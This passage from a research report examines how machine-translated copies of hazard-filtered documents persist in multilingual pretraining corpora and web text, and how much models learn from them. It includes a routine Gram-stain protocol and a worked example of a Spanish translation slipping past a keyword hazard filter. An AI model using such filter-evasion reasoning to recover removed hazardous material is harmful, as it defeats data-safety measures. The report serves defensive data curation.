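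Leaving out machine-translated pages may not make a model worse. Katz and colleagues avoided mC4 and built a new Yiddish corpus of 915 million words, about 720 million of them from digitised books. The model they trained on it did better on their Yiddish tests than other open models of similar size. They did not train a comparison model on the machine-translated pages, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving them out. Their approach also relied on a library of more than 12,000 digitised books, which many small languages don't have.

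For languages without such a library, some developers deliberately add machine-translated text. Idahl and colleagues translated English documents from the highest-scoring part of an existing web corpus, so that other languages would get translations of good text. A rule against all machine translation would exclude this material along with the advertising pages. A developer who wants to keep it would have to check the English documents for hazards before translating them, and would still need another way to find translated copies in web text.

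## Translated copies of scientific papers and protocols

The Amazon study does not establish how much of the web's translated text is scientific or technical, and there is still no reliable figure. Several kinds of site publish such text in translation, and some have explained how and why. A textbook library and a publisher of laboratory videos translate their own material, while forums and patent databases translate other people's writing. All the examples below are harmless, and most are teaching material.

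### Publishers that translate their own material

The best-documented case is LibreTexts, a free textbook project. Its founder, Delmar Larsen, told a mailing list on open educational resources that the project had machine-translated 100,000 English pages into Spanish. He called this an imperfect stopgap that people could improve later, and said demand for Spanish textbooks was high. Within about 18 months, the Spanish library was the project's second most popular, with more than 50 million page views a year.

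LibreTexts built its translation software with Amazon Web Services. The program loads an English text, translates it and saves the result as pages in another LibreTexts library. According to Larsen, it can convert any new book into any of 100 languages.

LibreTexts has also translated its whole site, about half a million pages, into Ukrainian for teachers and students displaced by the war. According to OE Global's *LibreTexts Ukrainian Library*, the project first offered real-time translation, which need not leave a stored copy, and then a complete machine translation that anyone can read and export.

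Both libraries are free and have their own web addresses, so crawlers can probably collect them. It is unclear whether each page links to its English original. Textbooks are less likely than research papers to contain material that a hazard filter is meant to remove, but the project shows that technical text can now be translated cheaply in bulk. If LibreTexts translated half a million pages into all 100 languages, it would produce 50 million pages, equal to about 1% of the number of documents in FineWeb2.

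JoVE, the Journal of Visualized Experiments, publishes videos of laboratory techniques with written instructions. It first translated a set of teaching videos into Chinese, Japanese and French, according to Newswise's *Bringing Scientific Research Beyond the English Speaking World*. Its chief executive said translation would spread advanced scientific knowledge and improve science teaching. The site now offers 15 languages, apparently counting English. According to JoVE's *How to Select a Language?*, visitors can change the language of the page text, subtitles and voiceover. Neither source states whether people or software produce the translations, but mistakes in the Spanish suggest software.

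Crawlers can reach only part of this material. JoVE reserves most of its videos for subscribing institutions and makes about 10% of its video articles free or open.

Journals could also publish machine translations of their research papers. In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2025) used large language models to translate published articles from several disciplines into 28 languages. Their method preserves JATS XML, a standard format that records an article's structure, so a journal could add the translations to its existing publishing system. The paper demonstrates the method but doesn't show how many journals have posted such translations.

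### Forums and reposted text

Reddit, a discussion site with forums on many technical subjects, automatically translates what its users write. The company wants more users outside the English-speaking world and planned to have search engines index the translations, according to Slator's *Reddit Expands AI Translation*. It also said it would label translated posts and let readers see the original. Users can also post in their own language and have the software translate their words into the community's language, according to PPC Land's *Reddit expands machine translation to 35 countries boosting global access*.

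Reddit was spending millions of dollars a quarter on machine translation by the third quarter of 2024, according to *Reddit AI translations have scaled across languages and Google rankings are booming*, an analysis by the search consultancy GSQi. In a follow-up, *Global Growth Gone Wild*, GSQi found that the translated pages ranked extremely well in Google. Some pages had 31 hreflang tags, which tell search engines where to find versions for other languages or regions. Some of these tags may be for regions, so there may be fewer than 31 languages.

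Google's crawler can evidently reach these translations. Common Crawl may not have them, because a site can admit one crawler and refuse another.

Google Search can translate results into 21 languages, including English, but Google "doesn't host any translated pages". It translates the original when a reader opens the link. A crawler that follows ordinary links would find only the original page, so this service adds few translated copies to web corpora.

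There is less evidence for three other possible sources: translated mirrors of Wikipedia, sites that translate research preprints, and advertising sites that repost answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Stack Exchange's licence allows anyone to copy and adapt its users' posts if they credit the author and keep the same licence. A site could therefore translate thousands of programming answers without asking permission, but it is unclear how many do.

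### A Gram stain in English and Spanish

A routine teaching protocol shows how much technical detail can survive translation. JoVE has a video on Gram staining, a method of dyeing bacteria to sort them into two broad groups under a microscope. The narration is available as text in English and Spanish. Both JoVE's English text and JoVE's Spanish one describe the following steps:

1. Mix 10 g of soil into 95 mL of phosphate-buffered saline, dilute it further and spread samples on plates.
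2. After 3 to 5 days at room temperature, choose a dilution with 30 to 300 separate colonies. Grow a chosen colony on a new plate for another day or two.
3. Mix a little of the colony with water on a glass slide, let it dry and pass it quickly through a flame.
4. Apply crystal violet for 2 to 3 minutes, then rinse.
5. Cover with Gram's iodine for 2 minutes, then rinse.
6. Wash with 95% ethanol until no more dye comes off, then rinse at once.
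7. Add safranin for 30 seconds, rinse and dry.

The quantities, times and concentration in this list all survive in the Spanish, and so does the order of the steps. A reader could also recognise every reagent. Most of the mistakes affect the names of tools and actions:

| English | Spanish | What the Spanish means |
|---|---|---|
| additional 1 to 10 dilutions | de 1 a 10 diluciones adicionales | between one and ten more dilutions |
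| sterile inoculating loop | circuito de inoculación estéril | sterile inoculation circuit |
| a fresh plate | un plato fresco | a fresh dish, as in food |
| plating onto a medium | enchapar en un medio | veneering in a medium |
| a glass side (a misprint for "slide") | un lado del vidrio | one side of the glass |

The misprint is good evidence that the Spanish came from this English text. The Spanish text has no machine-translation label or link to the original, so a developer who has only the extracted text would have to use mistakes like these to infer that it was machine-translated and to identify its source.

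Most of the mistakes would not stop a trained microbiologist. Elsewhere the Spanish uses *asa*, the correct word for the loop, so a reader can work out what the "circuit" is. The dilution mistake matters more because the Spanish narration gives a number of dilutions but no ratio. JoVE's *Gram Staining of Bacteria from Environmental Sources*, the written version of the protocol, calls for "1:10 dilutions", each of which weakens the sample tenfold. Someone who halved the concentration four times would weaken the sample 16-fold instead of 10,000-fold, and the resulting plates would probably be too crowded to use.

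The translation also makes the ethanol step ambiguous. The English instruction is to continue until the stain stops washing away, but the Spanish uses *mancha* for both the stain and the smear of bacteria on the slide. A beginner might wash for too long, which could remove the colour from bacteria that should keep it.

The same text shows how a translation can pass a keyword filter. Suppose a filter looked for whole-word matches to *crystal violet*, *safranin* and *peptidoglycan* and, like the Deep Ignorance filter, let through any document with fewer than two listed terms. The English narration contains all three. The Spanish has *safranina* and *peptidoglicano*, and usually *cristal violeta* or *violeta cristalino*, but it leaves *crystal violet* in English once, apparently by mistake. The filter would let the translation through because that is its only match. Adding the species name *Clostridium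 difficile* to the list would bring the count to two, since the name is the same in both texts.

Better translation software would probably make fewer mistakes. Kleidermacher and Zou tested their translated papers by having a language model write questions about each original, then checking whether the translation preserved the answers. The average score was 95.9%.

If a procedure had 20 essential details, each with a 95.9% chance of surviving translation independently of the others, the chance that all 20 survived would be 0.959²⁰, or about 43%. This estimate is rough, because some wrong answers may be errors by the model that answered the questions, and a mistake in a tool's name matters less than one in a quantity. Readers can also correct some mistakes from context, as with the Gram stain.

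### Partial translations and login pages

The Spanish version of a page may be mostly in English. JoVE's *Pure Cultures and Streak Plating* has appeared with the headings *Procedimiento* and *Resultados* above instructions still in English. *Técnicas de laboratorio asépticas* (2012), the Spanish page for another JoVE protocol, has a translated title and menus, but it lists the video chapters in English and omits the instructions, which anyone can read in English in *Aseptic Laboratory Techniques* (2012).

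Even the Spanish title mistranslates "Plating Methods", which refers to spreading microbes on plates, as being about coating (*revestimiento*). The German page, *Aseptische Labortechnik* (2012), has the same mistake, with *Überzug*.

Counting the foreign-language addresses on a site would therefore overstate the number of translated copies. A page with Spanish headings and English instructions is also less of a problem for an English-only filter, because the hazardous terms would still be in English, but only if the filter runs on it. A developer who sorts pages by language first and screens only those labelled English could miss such a page, since a short page with many Spanish menu items might be mislabelled.

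A login requirement can keep a crawler from one version of a text but not another. JoVE's written Gram-stain procedure breaks off after the first few steps, and the rest requires a login. The full narration, which covers the same procedure, has been readable without a login in both languages. The German page mentioned above also appeared at the address of a university library's proxy, a server that gives library users access to subscription sites. That copy held only a title and menus, but it shows that a publisher's material can be reached at addresses the publisher does not control.

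### Plagiarism by translation

Some people translate a text to pass it off as their own. *Deep Investigation of Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection Methods* (Ferrero and Schwab, 2017) calls this cross-language plagiarism and says that free machine translation helps it spread. Unlike Reddit, a plagiarist has good reason to hide the original, so the copy is unlikely to include a link that would help a developer trace it to its source.

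Ordinary plagiarism software may not help either. *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) describes tests with text translated between English, French and Arabic. None of the systems found a source in its original language. The only matches they reported were with translations already on the web, such as an Arabic Wikipedia article that was a translation of the English one.

These accidental matches suggest that a developer could look for translated copies by translating a removed document into Arabic and searching for similar Arabic text. However, MinHash needs most of the text to match, while plagiarism software can report a single matching passage. Two programs may translate the same paper too differently for MinHash to detect the match.

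Neither work counts cases in journals, so it is unclear how common translated plagiarism is or how much of it starts from English papers. There is also little evidence on how often translations stay online after a journal retracts the original. Retraction doesn't delete copies on other websites. If a plagiarised translation has no link to the original, the people who host it may never learn of the retraction.

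### Translated patents in C4

All these cases concern what is on the web, but for patents there is also evidence from C4, an English corpus of 156 billion tokens from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that patents.google.com supplied more of C4's text than any other website.

Google machine-translates patents into English when they exist only in other languages, and indexes the results. Dodge and colleagues found that more than 10% of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's. The machine-translated share could be smaller, because many of these offices also let applicants submit translations.

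These patents, which were translated into English, show that crawlers collect machine-translated technical documents and that a developer's cleaning steps can let them through. C4's developers kept only documents that a language classifier rated at least 99% likely to be English, and the translated patents passed because they were in English. Unlike these patents, copies of removed English documents would usually be translated out of English.

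A removed patent can also come back in different words. An inventor may file the same invention in several languages, and *Test Collections for Patent-to-Patent Retrieval and Patent Map Generation in NTCIR-4 Workshop* calls the group a patent family. Suppose a developer removes an American patent whose Japanese counterpart exists only in Japanese. Google's English translation of the counterpart would probably share too few word sequences with the American text for MinHash to match them.

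The hazard filter could catch the patent on a second check, but the text it checks may be worse. Software converted scans of some older patents into text before Google translated them. According to Dodge and colleagues, such software misspells some words and misses others entirely. A keyword list could therefore miss a misspelt term even though the document is in English.

C4 also contains a lot of text from the scientific publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer, so crawlers do reach English research papers. There appears to be no comparable count for translations from English. LibreTexts' Spanish pages may well be in FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0, but this is unconfirmed.

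## Corpora that developers translate themselves

When developers translate English web documents themselves and put the results straight into a corpus, there is no doubt that the copies are there.

Developers translate corpora themselves because good text is scarce in most languages. Idahl and colleagues count 659 billion tokens of Spanish in HPLT 3.0, but only 1.1 billion of Irish and 1 billion of Maltese. Their translated corpus, MultiSynt/MT, has 167 billion tokens of Irish and 178 billion of Maltese. It is larger than HPLT 3.0 in 28 of its 36 languages.

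### TransWebEdu

This project began in 2024 with translations into French, German and Spanish. For the later and larger version, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translated a random sample of about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. The process has three steps:

1. A program splits each English document into sentences.
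2. A translation model, NLLB-200-1.3B, translates each sentence separately.
3. The program joins the translated sentences in their original order and restores the line breaks.

NLLB-200-1.3B is a small model from a family that covers 200 languages. The team chose it to see whether fairly rough translations would still be useful for training.

The corpus has 1.7 trillion tokens in ten languages, including English. The token counts and average document lengths imply about 97 million documents in each language. Arabic has the most tokens only because the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks Arabic into smaller pieces. A hazardous document in the English sample would normally have nine translated copies, one in each of the other languages.

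Wang and colleagues trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion of these tokens. The table compares its average accuracy on tests of reasoning and understanding with that of Llama 3.2, which is about the same size, and Gemma, which is twice as large.

| Language | Tokens in the corpus | TransWebLLM | Llama 3.2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (source) | 115 billion | 56.3% | 58.2% | 62.4% |
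| Arabic | 311 billion | 39.3% | 34.8% | 37.3% |
| French | 144 billion | 46.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| German | 141 billion | 41.0% | 39.7% | 44.3% |
| Indonesian | 174 billion | 47.5% | 44.7% | 48.3% |
| Italian | 140 billion | 45.8% | 40.9% | 44.6% |
| Russian | 157 billion | 46.4% | 45.4% | 48.6% |
| Spanish | 141 billion | 45.3% | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| Swahili | 184 billion | 44.4% | 38.3% | 40.2% |
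| Welsh | 201 billion | 38.7% | 31.8% | 32.3% |

TransWebLLM did better than Llama 3.2 in all nine translated languages, although Llama 3.2 had 9 trillion tokens of training data. The largest gains were in Welsh and Swahili, where other text is hardest to find.

The model scored 65% on a test of French grammar and vocabulary, while the other models scored between 72% and 79%. Further training on 90 billion tokens, about half of them ordinary web text, raised its score to 75%.

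On Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the model scored 25.7%, about the same as guessing. Several other small models did no better, so the score may reflect the exam's difficulty more than what a model can learn from translations. A final version, also trained on multiple-choice questions, code and worked answers, scored 32.3%.

The choice of translation software made little difference to scores on the reasoning tests. For the 2024 version, the team had translated about 54 million documents with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. A model trained on the Mistral translations averaged 46.7% across four languages, and one trained on NLLB translations of the same documents averaged 47.2%. Idahl and colleagues got a similar result in Swedish with three other translation systems.

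Developers can therefore use small, cheap translation models. Wang and colleagues report that each language took at most 168 hours on a single graphics processor. This is surprisingly low compared with the roughly 4,600 processor-hours per language that the smallest models used by Idahl and colleagues needed, although those ran on different hardware with slower settings. A well-funded university group could afford even the higher figure.

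### HPLT's translations and MultiSynt/MT

Oepen and colleagues in the HPLT consortium did something similar on a larger scale. They took 28 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and 100 billion from the highest-rated part of Nemotron-CC, an English web corpus from NVIDIA. They translated both samples into 36 languages, mostly European, with small open models called OPUS-MT. This produced about 1 trillion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and 2.3 trillion from Nemotron-CC.

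The FineWeb-Edu translations are available as *transweb-edu v1syn* from OPUS, a public library of parallel text. Despite its name, the corpus is separate from TransWebEdu. Its OPUS page lists 42.7 billion sentences in 1.36 billion files. The number of files is exactly divisible by 37, the number of languages including English, which gives 36.7 million files per language. Each file is probably one document.

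The Nemotron-CC translations became part of MultiSynt/MT, which had grown to 4.8 trillion tokens by 2026. For some languages, Idahl and colleagues also published translations by one or two versions of Tower+, a larger translation model. So one English document can have up to 57 translations in the release: 36 from the small models, 16 from the smaller Tower+ and 5 from the larger one.

In five languages, models trained on the corpus's translations needed 28 billion tokens to match models trained on 100 billion tokens of HPLT 2.0. Idahl and colleagues warn that the better English source may explain the whole gain. Models trained on text originally written in Norwegian were still better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions about Norway.

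More of this material is likely to appear. MultiSynt, a joint initiative of two European language-model projects, publishes the corpus and dozens of models, many named after the translated data. NVIDIA, a commercial developer, also includes translated questions and answers in a published sample of its Nemotron models' training data.

### Filtering before or after translation

A developer who plans to filter and translate the same English documents can do either first. If the developer filters first, the hazardous documents that the filter catches are never translated. An English-only filter is then enough for every language, except for the hazardous documents it misses in English.

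If a developer translates a corpus before filtering it, the filter has to recognise hazardous documents in Spanish, Welsh and every other target language, or the developer has to trace each translation back to its source. The same problem arises when a developer filters first but later improves the filter, because the new version may remove English documents that already have translations.

A developer who downloads a translated corpus can't remove documents from the English source before translation. The translations come from whatever the source contained when the corpus was made, and later removals from the source don't change them. For example, BritLLM's *TransWebLLM* page gives April 2025 as the date of TransWebEdu's last update. If FineWeb-Edu's maintainers removed a document after that, its nine translations would still be available in TransWebEdu.

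Many people appear to use such downloads. HPLT's translations of FineWeb-Edu had 44,400 downloads, according to the counter in *DATASETS*, a list of corpora saved by anssio, a user of the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

The documentation for these corpora describes how their makers selected good text, but no hazard filter:

| Corpus | How the English was selected | Documented link to the English source | Hazard filter before translation |
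|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebEdu | Educational value | None | None described |
| HPLT's FineWeb-Edu translations | Educational value | Alignment by document and segment | None described |
| MultiSynt/MT | Quality classifier | Source identifier in every row | None described |

A filter could still have been applied to the English source earlier. But a quality classifier cannot replace such a filter, because it may score a clear and accurate technical document highly whether or not the document is hazardous. Selecting for educational value may even increase the share of technical text.

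For HPLT, Oepen and colleagues exclude crawled documents that contain leaked passwords or access keys, and they mark personal information. Neither step screens for hazardous technical content.

### An English removal that left the translations in place

MultiSynt/MT is a real example of this, although it involves benchmark questions instead of hazardous text. Idahl and colleagues wanted to know whether their English source contained material from their evaluation benchmarks. Such contamination can make a model look more capable than it is.

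They searched the English documents for sequences of 8 to 13 words that also appeared in the tests, ignoring sequences that were common in the corpus. The search flagged 34,969 of the 155 million documents, or about 0.02%. (The paper prints 0.0002%, which does not match its counts.) About two thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with short passages.

The team then trained one small English model with the flagged documents and another without them. The two performed about equally well throughout training, so the team judged the risk low and released the translations without removing anything. If each flagged document has a translation in all 36 languages, the release contains about 1.26 million translated copies of documents that the team removed from the English text for its experiment.

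That was a reasonable decision for benchmark questions, but the experiment doesn't show that leaving in hazardous documents would be equally harmless. A few detailed documents could matter even if they don't change average test scores.

### Tracing a removed document by its identifier

Suppose an English corpus has three records, A17, A18 and A19. A developer translates all three into Spanish and Welsh, and stores the English identifier with each translation. A hazard filter then removes A18 from the English corpus.

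| Translated row | Stored identifier | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish 1 | A17 | Keep |
| Spanish 2 | A18 | Delete |
| Spanish 3 | A19 | Keep |
| Welsh 1 | A17 | Keep |
| Welsh 2 | A18 | Delete |
| Welsh 3 | A19 | Keep |

The developer searches the middle column for A18 and deletes two rows. If the stored identifiers are correct, this removes every translation made from A18 and nothing else. It works equally well in every language, and nobody has to read or classify the translated text.

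Without the middle column, deleting A18 from the English corpus has no effect on the Spanish and Welsh rows. A developer who assumes that the second row in each language translates the second English record could delete the wrong document. If the Welsh translation of A17 failed and the software left it out, the second Welsh row would be the translation of A19, so the developer would delete a harmless document and keep the hazardous one.

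The Mistral translations probably have gaps like this. The published token counts and average lengths imply about 54.1 million documents each in English, French and German, but only 52.7 million in Spanish. If these estimates are right, about 1.4 million Spanish translations are missing, and matching by row number alone would pair many documents wrongly.

### Which corpora allow this

Real identifiers are longer but work in the same way. Each record in FineWeb-Edu contains a unique code, along with the name of the crawl and the page's web address, as the sample records in Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* show. Each row in MultiSynt/MT contains the code of its Nemotron-CC source document.

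The search also takes little computing power. At the strong Deep Ignorance filter's removal rate of 8.42%, a developer would remove about 13 million of the 155 million English documents behind MultiSynt/MT. At 16 bytes per code, the whole list would take up about 210 megabytes and fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. A program could then read through the translations once and drop every row whose code is on the list.

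A developer can also use the stored code to screen a ready-made corpus that nobody has filtered for hazards. They can look up the English originals in Nemotron-CC, run an English-only filter on them, and delete the translations of every document that fails. They then check 155 million English documents once instead of their translations in 36 languages.

Finding a removed document in HPLT's FineWeb-Edu translations takes an extra step if the developer has only the document's text. OPUS supplies the English documents and files that align them with their translations. The developer can search the English documents with MinHash, then use the alignment files to find the matching translations. These files also align smaller segments, so a developer could remove one hazardous passage and keep the rest of the document.

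TransWebEdu is harder to clean. Its dataset card, BritLLM's *TransWebEdu*, lists a separate set of files for each language and does not mention source identifiers. The files may still contain a usable link between the translations and their sources, but a developer would have to check. The older French translations are a separate download, BritLLM's *TransWeb-Edu-French* (2024), so a developer could obtain them without the English originals.

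### Where the link stops working

A stored identifier usually refers to one capture of a page. If Common Crawl collected the same article in 2019 and 2021, the two captures have different identifiers. A developer who removes the 2019 capture from one corpus could miss a translation of the 2021 capture in another. Comparing web addresses or running MinHash on the English originals would catch most of these cases.

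Removing a document from the published corpus also doesn't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded. OPUS accepts takedown requests from copyright owners, but promises only to remove the material from "the next release of the corpus". A developer with an older release would have to learn of the change and delete the document themselves.

The identifier can also get lost. Training software needs only the text, so anyone preparing or combining corpora may discard the other columns. Idahl and colleagues point out that their translations may end up in future web crawls. They label the corpus as synthetic, but a page that reproduces one of its translations may have neither the label nor the identifier. A developer who collected that page would have to search for the translation as they would for any other translated copy on the web.

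## Whether a model learns the same thing from a translation

A translated copy in a pretraining corpus matters only if the model learns something from it that a user can extract. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a model on translations of removed hazardous documents and then tests it in English. In the closest controlled experiments, researchers train a model on translated benchmark questions, a form of contamination, and check whether its score on the English benchmark rises.

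### Test questions in seven languages

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used LLaMA3-8B to translate three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages. They then continued pretraining two multilingual models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, on the translations, with the correct answers included. Each training run used one benchmark in one language, and they tested the resulting model on the English original. For comparison, they also trained models on the English questions.

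The table shows the results for MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions on many subjects. The share of the English gain is the rise in accuracy after training on a translation, divided by the rise after training on the English version. For LLaMA3-8B and Spanish, the share is (80.62 − 63.82) / (98.01 − 63.82), or 49%.

| Language of the training questions | LLaMA3-8B accuracy | Share of English gain | Qwen1.5-7B accuracy | Share of English gain |
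|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 63.82% | – | 60.09% | – |
| English | 98.01% | 100% | 97.89% | 100% |
| Spanish | 80.62% | 49% | 77.50% | 46% |
| Italian | 79.89% | 47% | 75.02% | 39% |
| French | 79.16% | 45% | 76.13% | 42% |
| Chinese | 71.12% | 21% | 67.91% | 21% |
| Korean | 68.11% | 13% | 61.99% | 5% |
| Japanese | 66.15% | 7% | 62.34% | 6% |
| German | 65.26% | 4% | 73.20% | 35% |

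Yao and colleagues conclude that European languages carry over into English more strongly than Asian ones. Qwen's MMLU results fit this, but LLaMA gained less from German than from any of the three Asian languages. If both models trained on the same German translation, poor translation probably doesn't explain LLaMA's result, because Qwen recovered 35% of the gain from it. An unlucky training run may explain it, since the paper gives only one score for each combination of model and language.

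They also describe a consistent improvement of 5% to 10% on MMLU, but only the two Chinese results fall in that range. Of the other twelve gains, five are below 5 points and seven are above 13.

Results varied even more between benchmarks than between languages. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, training on any of the translations gave between 67% and 95% of the gain from training on the English version. Most of the answer options are numbers, which look the same in Korean and English. On ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test, half of the models trained on translations did worse than the clean model, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translation. A translated protocol usually keeps its numbers too, but a quantity is little use unless the model connects it with the right reagent and step.

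A model can score higher on a benchmark without understanding the subject better. Yao and colleagues made an easier version of each benchmark by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. Unrelated options should be easy to rule out, and the clean LLaMA model's MMLU score rose from 64% to 90%. But the score of the model trained on Spanish questions fell from 81% to 63%, and that of the model trained on French fell from 79% to 36%. These models had apparently learned to recognise correct answers without reliably linking them to their questions. Someone looking for a hazardous procedure has no list of options to choose from, so recognising correct answers would help them less than the benchmark gain implies.

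On this easier test, LLaMA scored 29.5% after German training, about 60 points below the clean model. The German questions may have strongly affected its English answers without raising its score on the original test, or such intensive training may have damaged the model more generally.

### Arabic questions and four smaller experiments

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions, translated into Arabic. They used MMLU and XQuAD, a reading test in which the model finds the answer in a passage and is scored from 0 to 1 on how much its answer overlaps with the correct one.

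| Model | MMLU, no Arabic | MMLU, all the Arabic | XQuAD, no Arabic | XQuAD, all the Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 0.302 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 0.364 | 0.569 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 0.364 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 0.457 | 0.564 |

English MMLU accuracy rose in all four models with each increase in Arabic exposure. The XQuAD results were mixed. Mistral improved at 10% exposure, then fell far below its starting point. Remembering a question probably matters less on XQuAD, because the passage contains the answer.

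The models that saw more Arabic also had more training overall, which Abbas and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The Llama results suggest that the extra training affected scores. When Llama's training data included a tenth of the test questions, its MMLU score rose 4.9 points, out of a maximum of 6.7 that perfect recall of those questions could have added. When the data included all of the questions, its score rose only 9.9 points, although perfect recall could have added 66.8. It is hard to see why the model would remember most of a small sample but so little of the full set, so some of the 4.9-point gain probably came from extra practice with multiple-choice questions.

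There was also no comparison with models trained on the same test questions in English, so the share of the English gain is unknown.

### Why English tests missed the exposure

Both teams tested whether standard contamination tests would reveal what the models had seen. Most of these tests check for memorised English wording. Translation changes the wording, so the tests fail for much the same reason as MinHash.

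Yao and colleagues tried three:

- N-gram accuracy. The tester gives the model a question and measures how much of the wording of the answer options it reproduces. For LLaMA on MMLU, the figure was 10% for the clean model, 73% after English training and between 2% and 5% after training on translations.
- Shared likelihood. The tester checks whether the model gives the benchmark a higher probability in its published order than in shuffled orders. This flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations. At the threshold used, about two out of 42 clean models would show up by chance.
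- Guided prompting. The tester hides one answer option and asks the model to supply it. LLaMA managed this for 8.2% of MMLU questions when clean, 4.8% after English training and 1.4% after Spanish, so the test was no help even with English exposure.

Abbas and colleagues tried two other detection methods. TS-Guessing shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model responds with the hidden option's original position, which happens 25% of the time by chance. Llama did so 64% of the time at half exposure, but Qwen stayed at or below about 26% and Mistral was close to zero. Min-K%++ looks for text that the model predicts with unusual confidence. It scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on MMLU, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

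They then compared each model's answers to the same question in English, Arabic and French. Three independent random guesses would agree about 6% of the time. Gemma's answers agreed on 27% of questions without Arabic exposure and 85% with full exposure, while Mistral's agreement rose only from 24% to 31%. Agreement alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a tendency to choose one letter could also produce it. Gemma got 28% of the English questions right, so most of its matching answers must have been wrong.

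A developer worried about hazardous knowledge can ask the model hazardous questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP-Bio. This is simpler than proving that the model saw a particular document. Knowledge the model learned in any language should raise its score if the model can use it in English.

### How closely this resembles a pretraining corpus

The benchmark experiments probably exaggerate what a model would learn from one translated document. Yao and colleagues trained on the same questions 36 times. A translated paper of 5,000 tokens would make up one part in three billion of a corpus the size of FineWeb, and the model might see it only once. The benchmark questions are also short, come with their answers and have the same format as the test. In a paper, the relevant details may be spread over many pages, and some may be mistranslated.

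Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied contamination in more realistic conditions. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and mixed in examples from a machine translation test. They varied the number of copies of each example (1, 10 or 100) and when in training the copies appeared.

Larger models were more sensitive, even to a single copy. When the examples contained both a sentence and its translation, the larger model's BLEU scores rose by up to 30 points, and its average gain was 2.5 times the smaller model's. More copies increased the effect.

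The effect also depended on when the model saw the test examples. In one case, the larger model's score jumped to about 70 soon after it saw them, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 or so training steps. Examples spread throughout training had the most lasting effect. Kocyigit and colleagues suggest that studies may overstate the problem if they add test questions after ordinary pretraining, as both benchmark experiments did.

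The effect also depended on how much of a language the corpus contained. Examples in languages almost absent from the training data made no measurable difference. A single Wolof copy of an English paper would therefore be a smaller concern than a Spanish one, at least for models of this size.

When the examples contained only one side of a translation pair, the gains were small and inconsistent. The test asked for translations, which one side of a pair doesn't supply, so this result doesn't show that a model would learn little from a Spanish document. The test also didn't measure whether a model can use a Spanish fact in English.

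### Facts learned in one language and used in another

*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) gives a reason to expect facts to transfer between languages less easily than skills. A model can develop a skill such as reasoning by generalising from many examples, but it knows a specific fact only if it learned that fact from its training data.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this with 2,048 invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote many documents that expressed each fact in different words and mixed them into the pretraining data of bilingual models. A model saw a given fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, then answered multiple-choice questions about it. The team fitted this equation:

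accuracy in language A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B + error

N_A and N_B are the number of times the model saw the fact in each language, and α is its accuracy without seeing the fact. β_A is the gain in language A accuracy from each exposure in A, and β_B is the gain in language A accuracy from each exposure in B. The ratio β_B / β_A is the value of an exposure in B relative to one in A. The team averaged the ratios for the two directions.

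| Languages | Model size | Value of one foreign exposure |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million parameters | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million parameters | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion parameters | 5.9% |

At these rates, a fact would have to appear in about 110 Arabic documents to help the small model as much as one English document would. For the larger model, it would have to appear in about 17. These figures are rough because accuracy rises more slowly after many exposures, while the equation gives every exposure equal weight.

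Even a weak effect can add up when a developer translates the same document many times. If each translation had 5.9% of the effect of one exposure to the English original, versions in all 36 languages of MultiSynt/MT would together have about the same effect as two English exposures. The 5.9% figure comes from Arabic, however, and may not hold for the other languages.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied a case closer to that of a removed document, but with the languages reversed. They continued pretraining a model trained on English on Persian web text, after removing information about the subjects of 500 facts from the Persian text. The English data still contained these subjects. They then tested the model in Persian with five similar answer options.

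| Training data | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% |
| English, then Persian without any sentence that named the subject | 32.4% |
| English, then Persian without sentences that named both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% |

Removing every mention of the subjects left 6.4 points of the 20.6-point gain from Persian training, or 31%. Some of this may come from a better general grasp of Persian, so the share transferred from English could be lower. The individual answers are clearer evidence of some transfer. After the strictest removal, the model answered 39.9% of questions correctly in Persian when it could answer them in English, compared with 24.4% when it couldn't.

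Accuracy in Persian depended heavily on how often the English data mentioned the subject. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, it stayed near the level of the model that had seen no Persian. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, it was 46% to 51%. Repetition also helps within a single language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports almost perfect recall of Russian facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. A specialised procedure from one removed paper would be mentioned far fewer than 1,000 times, unless many other documents described it.

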